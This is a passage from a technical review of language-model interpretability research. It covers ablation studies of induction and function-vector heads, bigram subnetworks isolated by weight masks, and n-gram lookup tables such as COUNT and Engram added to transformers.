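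Other parts of an induction head's layer also need checking. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zero-ablated the top induction head in eight small open models and, separately, the feed-forward layer beside it. Removing the feed-forward layer reduced copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, copying fell by 2.16 on the paper's scale without the feed-forward layer and by 1.41 without the head.

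### Copying lists

The clearest effects are on literal copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models a series of lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and had them copy the last list themselves. The table has the probability that a model followed one letter with the correct next one, after zero ablation of the heads with the highest induction scores or of randomly chosen other heads:

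| Model | No heads removed | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

With 50 heads removed, the difference between ablating induction heads and ablating random heads is large in both models. With 100 removed, either kind of ablation ruins performance on the task. The base version of Llama gave a less clear result even at 25 heads, where removing random heads did slightly more damage (a score of 0.46) than removing induction heads (0.54).

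Bajaj and colleagues also tested four base models on a prompt of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. Only one word had followed the repeated word before, so an in-context bigram model would give that word a probability of 1. The base models gave it between 0.0006 and 0.071. Large models evidently need more than one repeated word before they start copying, which makes sense because common words often recur without the same word following them.

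Gemma-2-9b had the highest of these probabilities, at 0.071. Removing its top 20 induction heads lowered it only to 0.053, but removing the top 30 lowered it to 0.002. Such a drop would be expected if several heads can do the same job, although removing 30 random heads also lowered the probability, to 0.022. In general, the heads that mattered were spread through the layers, since removing heads from only the top or bottom half of a model had less effect than removing the same number from throughout the model.

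### Learning invented labels

Crosbie and Shutova tested tasks harder than copying. In one, the prompt contained examples such as "X H X H: Foo" and "Z E W F: Bar", and the model had to label a new sequence of letters. In another, the examples were pairs of words, where a fruit and an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture and a profession "Bar". They made sure no example in the two-label word tasks shared a word with the question, so matching words exactly would not help.

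They mean-ablated the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest scores, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. For comparison they removed random heads from the same layers. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random | 3% pattern knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
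| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 | 45.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 37.4 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy with two labels and 25 per cent with four. Removing about ten heads therefore eliminated most of what Llama had learned from the examples of repeated letters.

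The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. In a task on whether sentences are subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1 per cent of Llama's heads cut this benefit by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. In a sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113 per cent, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. In hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

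The pattern knockout was meant to test whether the heads work through induction. It blocked attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category as the current one, which in the letter tasks meant labels, line breaks and colons. This reduced Llama's accuracy almost as much as removing the heads entirely, and reduced InternLM2's accuracy more than removal did. The blocked attention shifts to other tokens, so the heads' output may have misled InternLM2. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads rely on a fuzzy form of matching and copying. But the same block would impair any head that reads the example labels, including one that uses them to work out what the task is.

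### Heads that carry the task

In work published from 2023, two groups found that some attention heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task in a prompt. Adding this vector to the model's computation on another prompt can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for this in three steps. Take the task of giving antonyms:

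1. They ran the model on many correct prompts, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", and averaged the head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers, as in "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with the average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer, "slow", increased.

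In symbols, with p̃ for the shuffled prompt, y for the correct answer and ā for the head's average output:

function-vector score = P(y | p̃, head output set to ā) − P(y | p̃)

In "Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" (2025), Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, as an induction head and as a function-vector head. They then compared the top 2 per cent on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores were still related, because in most models the heads in each group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure.

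That correlation could make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each fell more than when they ablated random heads, consistent with Crosbie and Shutova's results. But when they spared any head in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about the same damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

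This is good evidence that most heads that copy random tokens are not needed for these tasks, but weaker evidence against induction as such. The ablation spared the heads that score highly on both measures, so it doesn't show which of their two abilities mattered. The test is also less symmetrical than it looks, because a function-vector head at the 95th percentile for induction still counts as a non-induction head.

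The two studies disagree less about the results than about which heads explain them. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate out function-vector heads, so some of the induction heads they removed may also have been of that type. Their tasks also favoured copying, because the correct label nearly always appeared in the prompt.

### Late loss or few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt think the biggest reason for the disagreement with the 2022 work is that it defined in-context learning differently. The 2022 work measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

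That measure misses damage that is equal at both positions. Suppose removing one set of heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both the 50th and 500th tokens, and removing another raises it by 0.05 at the 50th and 0.20 at the 500th. Removing the first set raises the loss more at both positions, but only removing the second changes the score.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison between function-vector heads and induction heads in three models with the depth and layout of a 3-billion-parameter transformer. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more in all three, and removing induction heads reduced the difference between early and late loss more. They also removed 9 per cent of the heads and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage soon levelled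 off for function-vector heads but kept growing for induction heads. In the conventionally trained model, function-vector heads still mattered more, even late in the text.

In the other two models, induction heads eventually overtook them. One model started training with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating layers, and the other applied one block of layers twice in each pass. Both lost more few-shot performance than the conventional model when Kapl and colleagues removed many induction heads. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in its original four layers. How much a model depends on induction therefore varies with how it was trained, even when depth and training text are the same.

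Şahin and colleagues measured the difference between the loss on early and late tokens in the context, using an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. The difference grew suddenly during training, as it had in 2022, but the jump disappeared when they recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden improvement that made induction heads look so important is thus mostly an improvement in copying. Copying is still a large part of predicting text, since 31.7 per cent of the tokens in their training data completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context.

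### Copying tokens and copying words

Some heads copy whole words rather than one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads. If a head is about to copy the whole word "waxwing", which might be split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", its output before "w" should already make "ax" more likely.

One study measured how much individual attention heads contribute to copying whole words and single tokens in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It ran a model on a prompt in which a word was due to be repeated, saved one head's output just before the repeat, and inserted that output into a prompt where the word had not appeared. The head's concept-copying score was the resulting increase in the probability of the word's second token. A parallel test with random tokens used the probability of the very next token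 to give a token-copying score. The two rankings of heads had little overlap in any of the models. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, as ordinary induction heads do, and concept heads attended to the end of the next word.

Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated the token heads and the concept heads separately while the models completed lists of ten words. Without its top token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words and translate. Without its top concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

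With 32 token heads removed, the models paraphrased text they were asked to copy. Llama-2-7b changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times", and Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The intact models copied both exactly.

Concept heads carry meaning that is largely independent of language. Moving the outputs of 80 of them from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt to a Japanese-to-Chinese one tended to make Llama-2-7b translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but kept the meaning. The two kinds of head overlap, since the top concept head in both Llama models was also the top function-vector head.

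Only token heads behave like an in-context n-gram model. Concept heads also retrieve something from earlier in the text, but a model could not predict a French word's English translation from counts of token sequences.

### Heads that change role

Models might need induction heads to learn few-shot tasks, even if they do not need them to perform those tasks once trained. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

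Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn a better mechanism, which then partly replaces it. Consistent with this, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The heads might instead combine both mechanisms throughout training, with their induction scores falling only because they attend to more things. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads outside the top induction group still does a lot of harm.

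Şahin and colleagues suppressed induction during training with a method they call HAPAX. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the context, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss, so copying it correctly did not lower the loss. After 5,000 steps, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model trained normally. A control model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out of the loss scored 93.5 per cent, so the drop was not caused by having fewer tokens in the loss.

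The HAPAX model could still learn tasks from a few examples. On 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded these cases, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. The HAPAX model improved at about the same time in training as the ordinary model, without any sudden change in its attention heads. It also developed function-vector heads, as the ordinary model did.

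The HAPAX model's higher score probably reflects a tendency to avoid repeats rather than a better ability to learn tasks. When a word recurs in HAPAX training, the next token counts towards the loss only if it did not follow that word earlier, so training rewards the model for avoiding repeats. This helps when the answer is certain to be new and hurts when it may not be. On three tasks that used whole sentences, the HAPAX model scored 9.4 per cent when the answer could appear among the examples and 18.1 per cent when it could not. The ordinary model scored 39.2 and 4.7 per cent respectively.

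HAPAX did not eliminate induction. One of the HAPAX model's 128 heads still had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, although six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token an induction head would copy. Part of the matching may arise with little training. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest induction score in the untrained model's later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

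## Isolating the parameters that make bigram predictions, 2025

The ablation studies of induction heads began with components that researchers could recognise by their behaviour. Stored bigrams are harder to spot because they may be spread over the embeddings, the attention heads and thousands of feed-forward neurons, very few of which respond to a single word. In April 2025 Chang and Bergen therefore searched all the weights in a model's layers at once for a small set that makes bigram predictions when every other weight in the layers is zero. They call such a set a bigram subnetwork.

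The larger aim was to give researchers a better starting point for testing other circuits. Inside a full model, an induction head may rely on hundreds of other components that nobody has explained. If researchers added the head to a network that only predicts bigrams, they could attribute any change in the predictions to the head with more confidence. Bigram prediction is a good base because it is simple and defined for every possible current token.

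### Training a mask over frozen weights

The search uses a mask, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each weight. The model runs with every weight multiplied by its mask value. A mask containing only 0s and 1s would define a subnetwork directly, but gradient descent needs quantities that it can change a little at a time. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, got around this by starting with soft choices and gradually hardening them. Each weight gets a trainable number m, and its mask value is:

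M = σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The multiplier β starts at 1 and grows during training, which pushes the mask value toward 0 or 1 even when m is close to zero. As β rises from 1 to 150, the mask value goes from 0.51 to 0.9994 when m is 0.05, and from 0.49 to 0.0006 when m is −0.05.

Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and the mask together to make smaller image classifiers. Chang and Bergen froze the weights, so training could only decide which ones to keep. They minimised this loss:

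Loss = CrossEntropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's predictions) + λ ‖M‖₁ / |M|

The first term is lowest when the masked model reproduces the bigram table. In the second term, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask values and |M| is their number, so the fraction is the average mask value. Once the values are close to 0 or 1, this average is the share of weights kept. With λ = 100, keeping another 1 per cent of the weights adds 1 to the second term, so the total loss falls only if the cross-entropy drops by more than 1.

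They tried eight values of λ from 0 to 1,000 on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. Training a mask took between 5,000 and 10,000 steps. They stopped when the number of mask values not yet close to 0 or 1 (between 0.1 and 0.9) fell below 1 per cent of the number above 0.9.

The mask does not cover the input and output embeddings or the layer normalisation parameters. In Pythia 1B, it covers 805 million weights, and every subnetwork keeps the remaining 200 million or so. The percentages below exclude the embeddings.

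### About ten million weights are enough

To test the subnetworks, Chang and Bergen correlated their surprisals with those of a bigram model. The best subnetwork reached a correlation above 0.95 in every model they tried. For closer study they chose much sparser ones, taking the smallest whose correlation was within 0.04 of what a mask could reach with no sparsity penalty:

| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork | Sparse subnetwork | Weights kept in the sparse one |
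|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

With no penalty for keeping weights, most masks kept about half of them, including weights that made no difference. But the correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size. That makes sense if the subnetwork reproduces a bigram table, since the table has about the same number of entries for small and large models.

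A surprisal correlation compares predictions only for the token that actually came next, though Chang and Bergen report similar patterns when comparing whole distributions. The subnetworks' text also resembles a bigram model's. Given "This is a sentence that", the Pythia 1B subnetwork continues "the most of the most popular in the first time", in which each word plausibly follows the one before it but the whole is meaningless.

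### Where the weights are and when they appear

In every model examined, the first feed-forward layer held more of the subnetwork than any other part. The rest of the subnetwork became more spread out during training. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, attention layers held 17.9 per cent of the subnetwork, with 11.6 per cent in the value and output matrices, which determine what a head writes, and 6.3 per cent in the query and key matrices. It is odd that the subnetwork includes query and key weights, because a bigram prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens. These weights may keep a head's attention on the current token, since without them the head would spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far.

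The masks' concentration in the first feed-forward layer doesn't show that the model stored its bigrams there. Chang and Bergen also trained masks on models at step 0, before any training, and the first feed-forward layer again held the largest share of the parameters kept. They suggest that next-token training may favour early layers in any transformer, perhaps because the gradients there are larger. If so, a mask trained by gradient descent on a similar loss would have the same bias.

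The subnetworks persist after the early phase of training in which the full model's predictions are most similar to bigrams. Chang and Bergen trained masks at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B and estimated how closely a subnetwork of a given size could match bigram predictions at each. The estimates peaked around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's similarity to bigrams had peaked. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights could then reach a correlation of 0.949. At the end of training, step 143,000, a subnetwork of the same size could reach only 0.919.

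The model apparently keeps improving its bigram statistics after they stop dominating its output, but they later become harder to extract with a few weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses those weights for subtler predictions.

### A turn in the first layer

A transformer's residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and must become a prediction of the next one. To find out where this change happens, Chang and Bergen recorded the stream after each layer for 128,000 tokens. For each layer, they fitted two linear maps, one from the stream to the original token embeddings and one from the stream to the model's final vectors. They then measured how far each map rotates its input.

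The rotation comes from the map's eigenvalues. A complex eigenvalue a + bi stretches part of the space and rotates it by the angle whose tangent is b/a. For example, an eigenvalue of 1 + i rotates it by 45 degrees. Chang and Bergen took the median angle over all the eigenvalues and ignored the stretching, because a longer vector in the same direction encodes the same information.

| Network and position | Rotation to current-token embeddings | Rotation to final vectors |
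|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, before the first layer | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| GPT-2 large, after the first layer | 56.2° | 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M bigram subnetwork, before the first layer | 0.0° | 68.5° |
| Pythia 160M bigram subnetwork, after the first layer | 47.0° | 34.5° |

After the first layer, GPT-2 large's residual stream is closer to next-token predictions than to the current token. The other full models and their bigram subnetworks also shift sharply toward next-token predictions in the first layer, although the shift is smaller in Pythia 1B's subnetwork.

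Any network that predicts the next token from an embedding has to make this turn somewhere, so it is expected in the subnetworks, which Chang and Bergen trained for that task. It is more informative that the subnetworks make the turn in the same layer as the full models. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model showed little or no turn, but this is a weak comparison because so few random weights leave the residual stream almost unchanged from one layer to the next.

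### Removing the subnetwork

Chang and Bergen then set the bigram subnetwork's weights to zero and kept the rest of the model. The loss on 1.2 million tokens of unseen text rose sharply, and GPT-2 large, given the same opening words as before, produced only line breaks. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size and structure had almost no effect on the loss, and GPT-2 large still wrote fluently.

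To compare the damage with the worst that removing so few weights could do, they also trained a second kind of mask, with the full model's own predictions as the target instead of the bigram table. This approximates the best way of pruning the model to a given size. Removing the bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing one of these pruned networks, and sometimes more, even though the pruned networks were slightly larger.

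The two kinds of subnetwork turned out to have a lot in common:

| Model | Bigram subnetwork | Pruned network | Overlap compared with chance | Bigram weights also in the pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 8.5% | 13.3% | 3.8 times | 61.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.17% | 0.93% | 15.3 times | 38.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 1.07% | 1.37% | 7.3 times | 14.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.10% | 0.71% | 12.7 times | 32.5% |

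The chance figures account for the possibility that both masks may be concentrated in the same parts of the model. In Pythia 1B, the two networks share about 520,000 weights, compared with about 34,000 expected by chance.

The sparsest pruned networks also behaved like bigram models. Their surprisals correlated more strongly with bigram surprisals than with those of the full model that Chang and Bergen had trained them to imitate. Bigram prediction is evidently a good use of weights when a network has very few.

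That finding makes the overlap less surprising, however. The two masks started from the same frozen weights, used the same training method and ended up with similar behaviour, so they were likely to select some of the same weights. The overlap shows that the method selects weights fairly consistently, but it is weaker evidence of what those weights do in the full model. Most of the bigram weights in Pythia 1B were also missing from the pruned network, and Chang and Bergen accept that other weights in a model might reproduce bigram predictions equally well.

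### Necessary for what?

Chang and Bergen conclude that bigram subnetworks are both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction, but the two parts of this claim rest on different behaviours. The subnetworks are sufficient for bigram prediction because they produce it alone, and they are necessary for the model to produce sensible text at all.

The whole model collapsed, rather than losing only its bigram statistics. A model that had lost only those statistics might no longer guess "Obama" after "Barack" alone, but it should still manage when "Barack Obama" had appeared earlier in the text, because an induction head could copy the name. Chang and Bergen define a circuit so that, ideally, removing it takes away the behaviour it performs and leaves the others. The model probably collapsed because the later layers depend on the first layer's turn towards next-token space.

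A general collapse is also not specific to bigrams. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters raised its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude and ruined its performance on every task tested. This damage does not show that those three neurons hold the model's knowledge of language. A random subnetwork is a weak control for this problem, because a random sample of 0.17 per cent of the weights would usually miss a handful of critical ones, whereas a trained mask may well include them.

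It is unclear how common such critical points are. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that certain single weights are critical in the OLMo models. But zeroing the largest weights in the corresponding matrices of five other models, including versions of Llama 3, had no measurable effect. The largest weights may not be the critical ones, so this result does not rule out critical points in Pythia or GPT-2. Removing the bigram subnetwork in pieces could show whether removing a few weights causes most of the damage.

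*Break It Down* (2023) used the same masking method in a more selective test. It trained masks to isolate one part of a multi-part task, then removed the resulting subnetwork and measured performance on both that part and another. If the network has a separate component for the target part, removing it should impair only that part. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with masks trained on random networks. The resulting subnetworks could still perform well, but removing them either reduced performance on every task to chance or, in a small language model, often left the target part intact and damaged the other. The researchers took both results as signs that the masks had not found separate working components. An equivalent test for bigrams would remove the bigram subnetwork and compare the damage on tokens that bigrams predict well with the damage on tokens that only the wider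 context can predict.

### Masks over random weights

A test of sufficiency can also mislead, because a mask with hundreds of millions of adjustable values can create a behaviour as well as reveal one. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes earlier work that reached 65.4 per cent accuracy at sorting images into ten categories by learning only which of a network's random, untrained weights to keep and which to mask.

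Chang and Bergen checked for this by training masks on random transformers, with no sparsity penalty so that each mask could do its best. They tried fully random models and random models with a trained model's embeddings inserted. They also removed every layer of the trained models, which leaves only the embeddings and layer normalisation. The figures are correlations with bigram surprisal:

| Model | Trained model, masked | Random model, masked | Random layers with trained embeddings, masked | Trained embeddings only |
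|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.305 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 | 0.628 |
| GPT-2 small (replication) | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 | 0.680 |

Masks did clearly worse on fully random models than on trained ones, which is evidence that the trained models contain bigram information. But random layers did as well as trained layers when combined with a trained model's embeddings. Most of the difference between trained and random models on this test therefore comes from the embeddings, which the mask does not change.

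The last column shows that the embeddings are not enough by themselves. The direct path from input to output embedding gives a poor bigram model here, so the layers must contribute something, but apparently a suitable selection of random weights can provide it. Similarly, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that two-layer transformers learned four algorithmic tasks perfectly when only the embeddings were trained and all the layers stayed random.

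The sparse subnetworks are better evidence than the best-performing ones because their masks can add much less new information. A mask that can keep or drop each of Pythia 1B's 805 million weights can encode up to 805 million bits, or about 100 megabytes, which could hold much of a bigram table. A mask that selects 1.4 million of those weights can encode only about 15 million bits, or less than 2 megabytes, so it has to rely much more on structure already in the model.

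Chang and Bergen did not apply the penalty in their controls with trained embeddings, so the most important comparison is missing. If random layers with trained embeddings could also reach 0.959 with 0.17 per cent of their weights, even the sparse result would reveal little about the trained layers. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their method might be too powerful a probe, but they argue from the ablations, the overlap with pruning and the first-layer turn that the subnetworks are not arbitrary. The ablation is the most convincing of these because it measures an effect on the intact model. It shows that the weights matter a great deal, but not whether this is because they hold bigrams.

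### Adding a bigram table to the output

Another way to test whether transformers use capacity to store n-grams is to give a model a ready-made n-gram table. If storing n-grams takes up weights that could serve another purpose, a model with the table should predict better than one of the same size without it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that the circuits would be small enough to understand. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. One circuit, which predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has only nine connections.

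Gao and colleagues added a complete bigram table to these models. At each position, the row for the current token goes directly into the final logits. They explain that without the table, the models would have to store bigram frequencies in their few remaining weights, taking up valuable space in the attention and feed-forward layers. The table is also easy to interpret. Adding it lowered the loss, as they had hoped.

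This result supports the idea that bigram prediction competes with other functions for a model's weights, at least when weights are extremely scarce. It probably exaggerates the competition in ordinary transformers, because the models studied also have sparse embeddings, so their direct path can hold much less of the bigram table than a normal model's could.

### Feeding counts into the input

Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, tested the idea on ordinary transformers with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Their method, COUNT, looks up n-grams of up to six tokens in a table built from the whole training corpus. For each context, the table lists the most common next tokens with scores based on their counts. COUNT weights those tokens' output vectors by their scores, averages the results across context lengths and adds the result to the current token's embedding.

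In the small text about cats and dogs, the context "saw the" gives "dog" a score of 1, and the context "the" gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. With just these two contexts, the average is 0.7 times the output vector for "dog" plus 0.3 times the one for "cat". The first layer therefore receives a representation of the current token and a prediction of the next one. If Chang and Bergen are right about the first layer's role, the first layer of an ordinary transformer has to compute roughly this information itself.

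An ordinary transformer needed between 46 and 89 per cent more computation to reach the same validation loss. On questions and exercises, the equivalent saving was smaller, between 6 and 56 per cent. (These estimates leave out the cost of the lookups, which slowed training of the largest model by 2 to 7 per cent.)

These numbers don't measure how much of an ordinary model is devoted to n-grams. The larger models used a 797-gigabyte table, hundreds of times the size of the models, and much of the benefit may come from rare n-grams that a model with a billion parameters could not have stored. But when Magnusson and colleagues replaced the table in a trained model with one less than a tenth as large, the model still did better than the ordinary transformer.

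One of their comparisons bears more directly on whether the counts free capacity in the model. They mixed the counts into the output probabilities of a 190-million-parameter model instead of feeding them into the input, either during training or only after the model had trained without counts. If the counts freed capacity because the model no longer had to learn n-grams, training with them should have worked better than adding them afterwards, but it did not. The possible gain may have been small, since the mixing weight started at only 0.1 and the network still had to make most of the prediction itself. Still, the result fits better with the view that counts help mainly as input for the layers to process, and less by saving the capacity needed to store them. COUNT at the input also did better than either way of mixing counts into the output.

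Because the table holds plain counts, the researchers could also change the information about word sequences available to a trained model. Replacing a quarter of the general table's influence with counts from mathematical, medical or legal texts lowered the average loss on tasks in each of those fields without further training. The trained model therefore depends on the particular statistics in the table. Chang and Bergen's ablations could not establish this for weights inside a model, because nobody knows how to replace the bigrams there with others.

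### Learned memories for short phrases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses a table of learned vectors in place of counts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call their module Engram. It converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers by means of a fixed formula known as a hash. Different n-grams can share a row, so Engram uses eight hashes for each length and joins the vectors they retrieve. It then compares the result with the residual stream to decide how much of it to use:

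α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the residual stream and k is a key computed from the retrieved vectors. Both are rescaled to a standard size and have d dimensions. Engram multiplies its output by α, so a phrase that does not fit the context contributes little.

This comparison is fairer than COUNT's because both models have the same total number of parameters. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues removed some of the experts and used the freed parameters for the table. In models of about 10 billion parameters, moving 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters worked best, lowering the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Moving much more raised the loss again. Even with only about 40 per cent left for the experts, the model did about as well as one with no table.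 A lookup can therefore do a large share of the experts' work just as well.

The 27-billion-parameter Engram model beat the baseline on tests of knowledge, as expected, and by a larger margin on some tests of reasoning. It scored 55.9 on one collection of hard reasoning problems, compared with 50.9 for the baseline. Cheng and colleagues argue that, with the table, the early layers don't have to assemble familiar phrases. They cite an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which a model's representation of the last word changed over the first six layers from a country to a royal title to a particular person.

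Two measurements support this account. The Engram model's intermediate layers were closer to its final prediction than the baseline's were to its own, especially in the early layers. The Engram model's fifth layer was also most similar to about the twelfth layer of the baseline, but this second measurement covered only the last tokens of named entities. The table is best at these tokens, so the shift may be smaller on other text.

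Evidence also suggests that the table frees attention for other work. Cheng and colleagues chose an Engram checkpoint whose loss matched the baseline's, then compared the two models after further training on long texts. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text, the baseline scored 84.2 and the Engram model 97.0.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual questions but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. This damage is more selective than the collapse Chang and Bergen saw, so it is better evidence of what the table does. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the model had never trained without the table, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch.

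The table seems to serve mainly to supply the meaning of phrases, though, rather than to predict the next token. Its gates opened most at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", where the useful information is what the phrase means. An ordinary n-gram table would instead list what comes after the phrase. Engram therefore shows that transformers spend considerable capacity on recognising short sequences of tokens, and that predicting what follows them is only part of this work. DeepSeek has kept the design. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram modules in blocks 2 and 15, the same positions as in the 27-billion-parameter experiment.

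Not every model benefits from such a table. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that had similar tables for pairs and triples of tokens. During training, both learned to shut the gates almost completely, and removing the tables made hardly any difference. The report attributes this to the first two layers, which already combined up to four neighbouring tokens by convolution, a fixed-width operation that takes little compute, before the tables could contribute anything. The tables were also small, with about 1.7 million rows each. For the next version, the developers plan to build a table of 50 billion parameters and fill it with rare facts.

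## Deriving early weights from corpus statistics, 2026

Chang and Bergen's masks can find weights that make bigram predictions in a trained model, but they can't show how training gave those weights their values. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculated from the training text what the first steps of training should do to each weight matrix. Near the start, one term of the gradient is much larger than the rest, and it depends only on simple statistics of the text, so anyone can predict the early weights from token counts before training the model.

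Bietti and colleagues had done similar calculations for artificial sequences, taking one matrix at a time and assuming that the others were already trained. Im and colleagues let all the matrices train together, on natural text.

### Three statistics from two sentences

The theorem describes an attention-only transformer with one head per layer. Each token's embedding is one-hot (all zeros except for a single 1), so the residual stream has one dimension for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Each weight matrix is itself a table with V rows and V columns, whereas Elhage and colleagues had to multiply several matrices together to get such tables.

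Suppose the training text consists of two sequences, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase mice". The last word of each has no successor, so only the first two words of each sequence count toward the frequencies. The frequencies are 1/2 for "chase", 1/4 each for "dogs" and "cats", and 0 for "mice".

The bigram mapping B compares how often j follows i with an even spread over the vocabulary:

B_ij = P(i) × [P(j | i) − 1/V]

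| Current token | dogs | cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | −0.063 | −0.063 | 0.188 | −0.063 |
| cats | −0.063 | −0.063 | 0.188 | −0.063 |
| chase | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| mice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interchangeability mapping S measures whether the same tokens tend to come directly before i and before j:

S_ij = Σ_k B_ki B_kj

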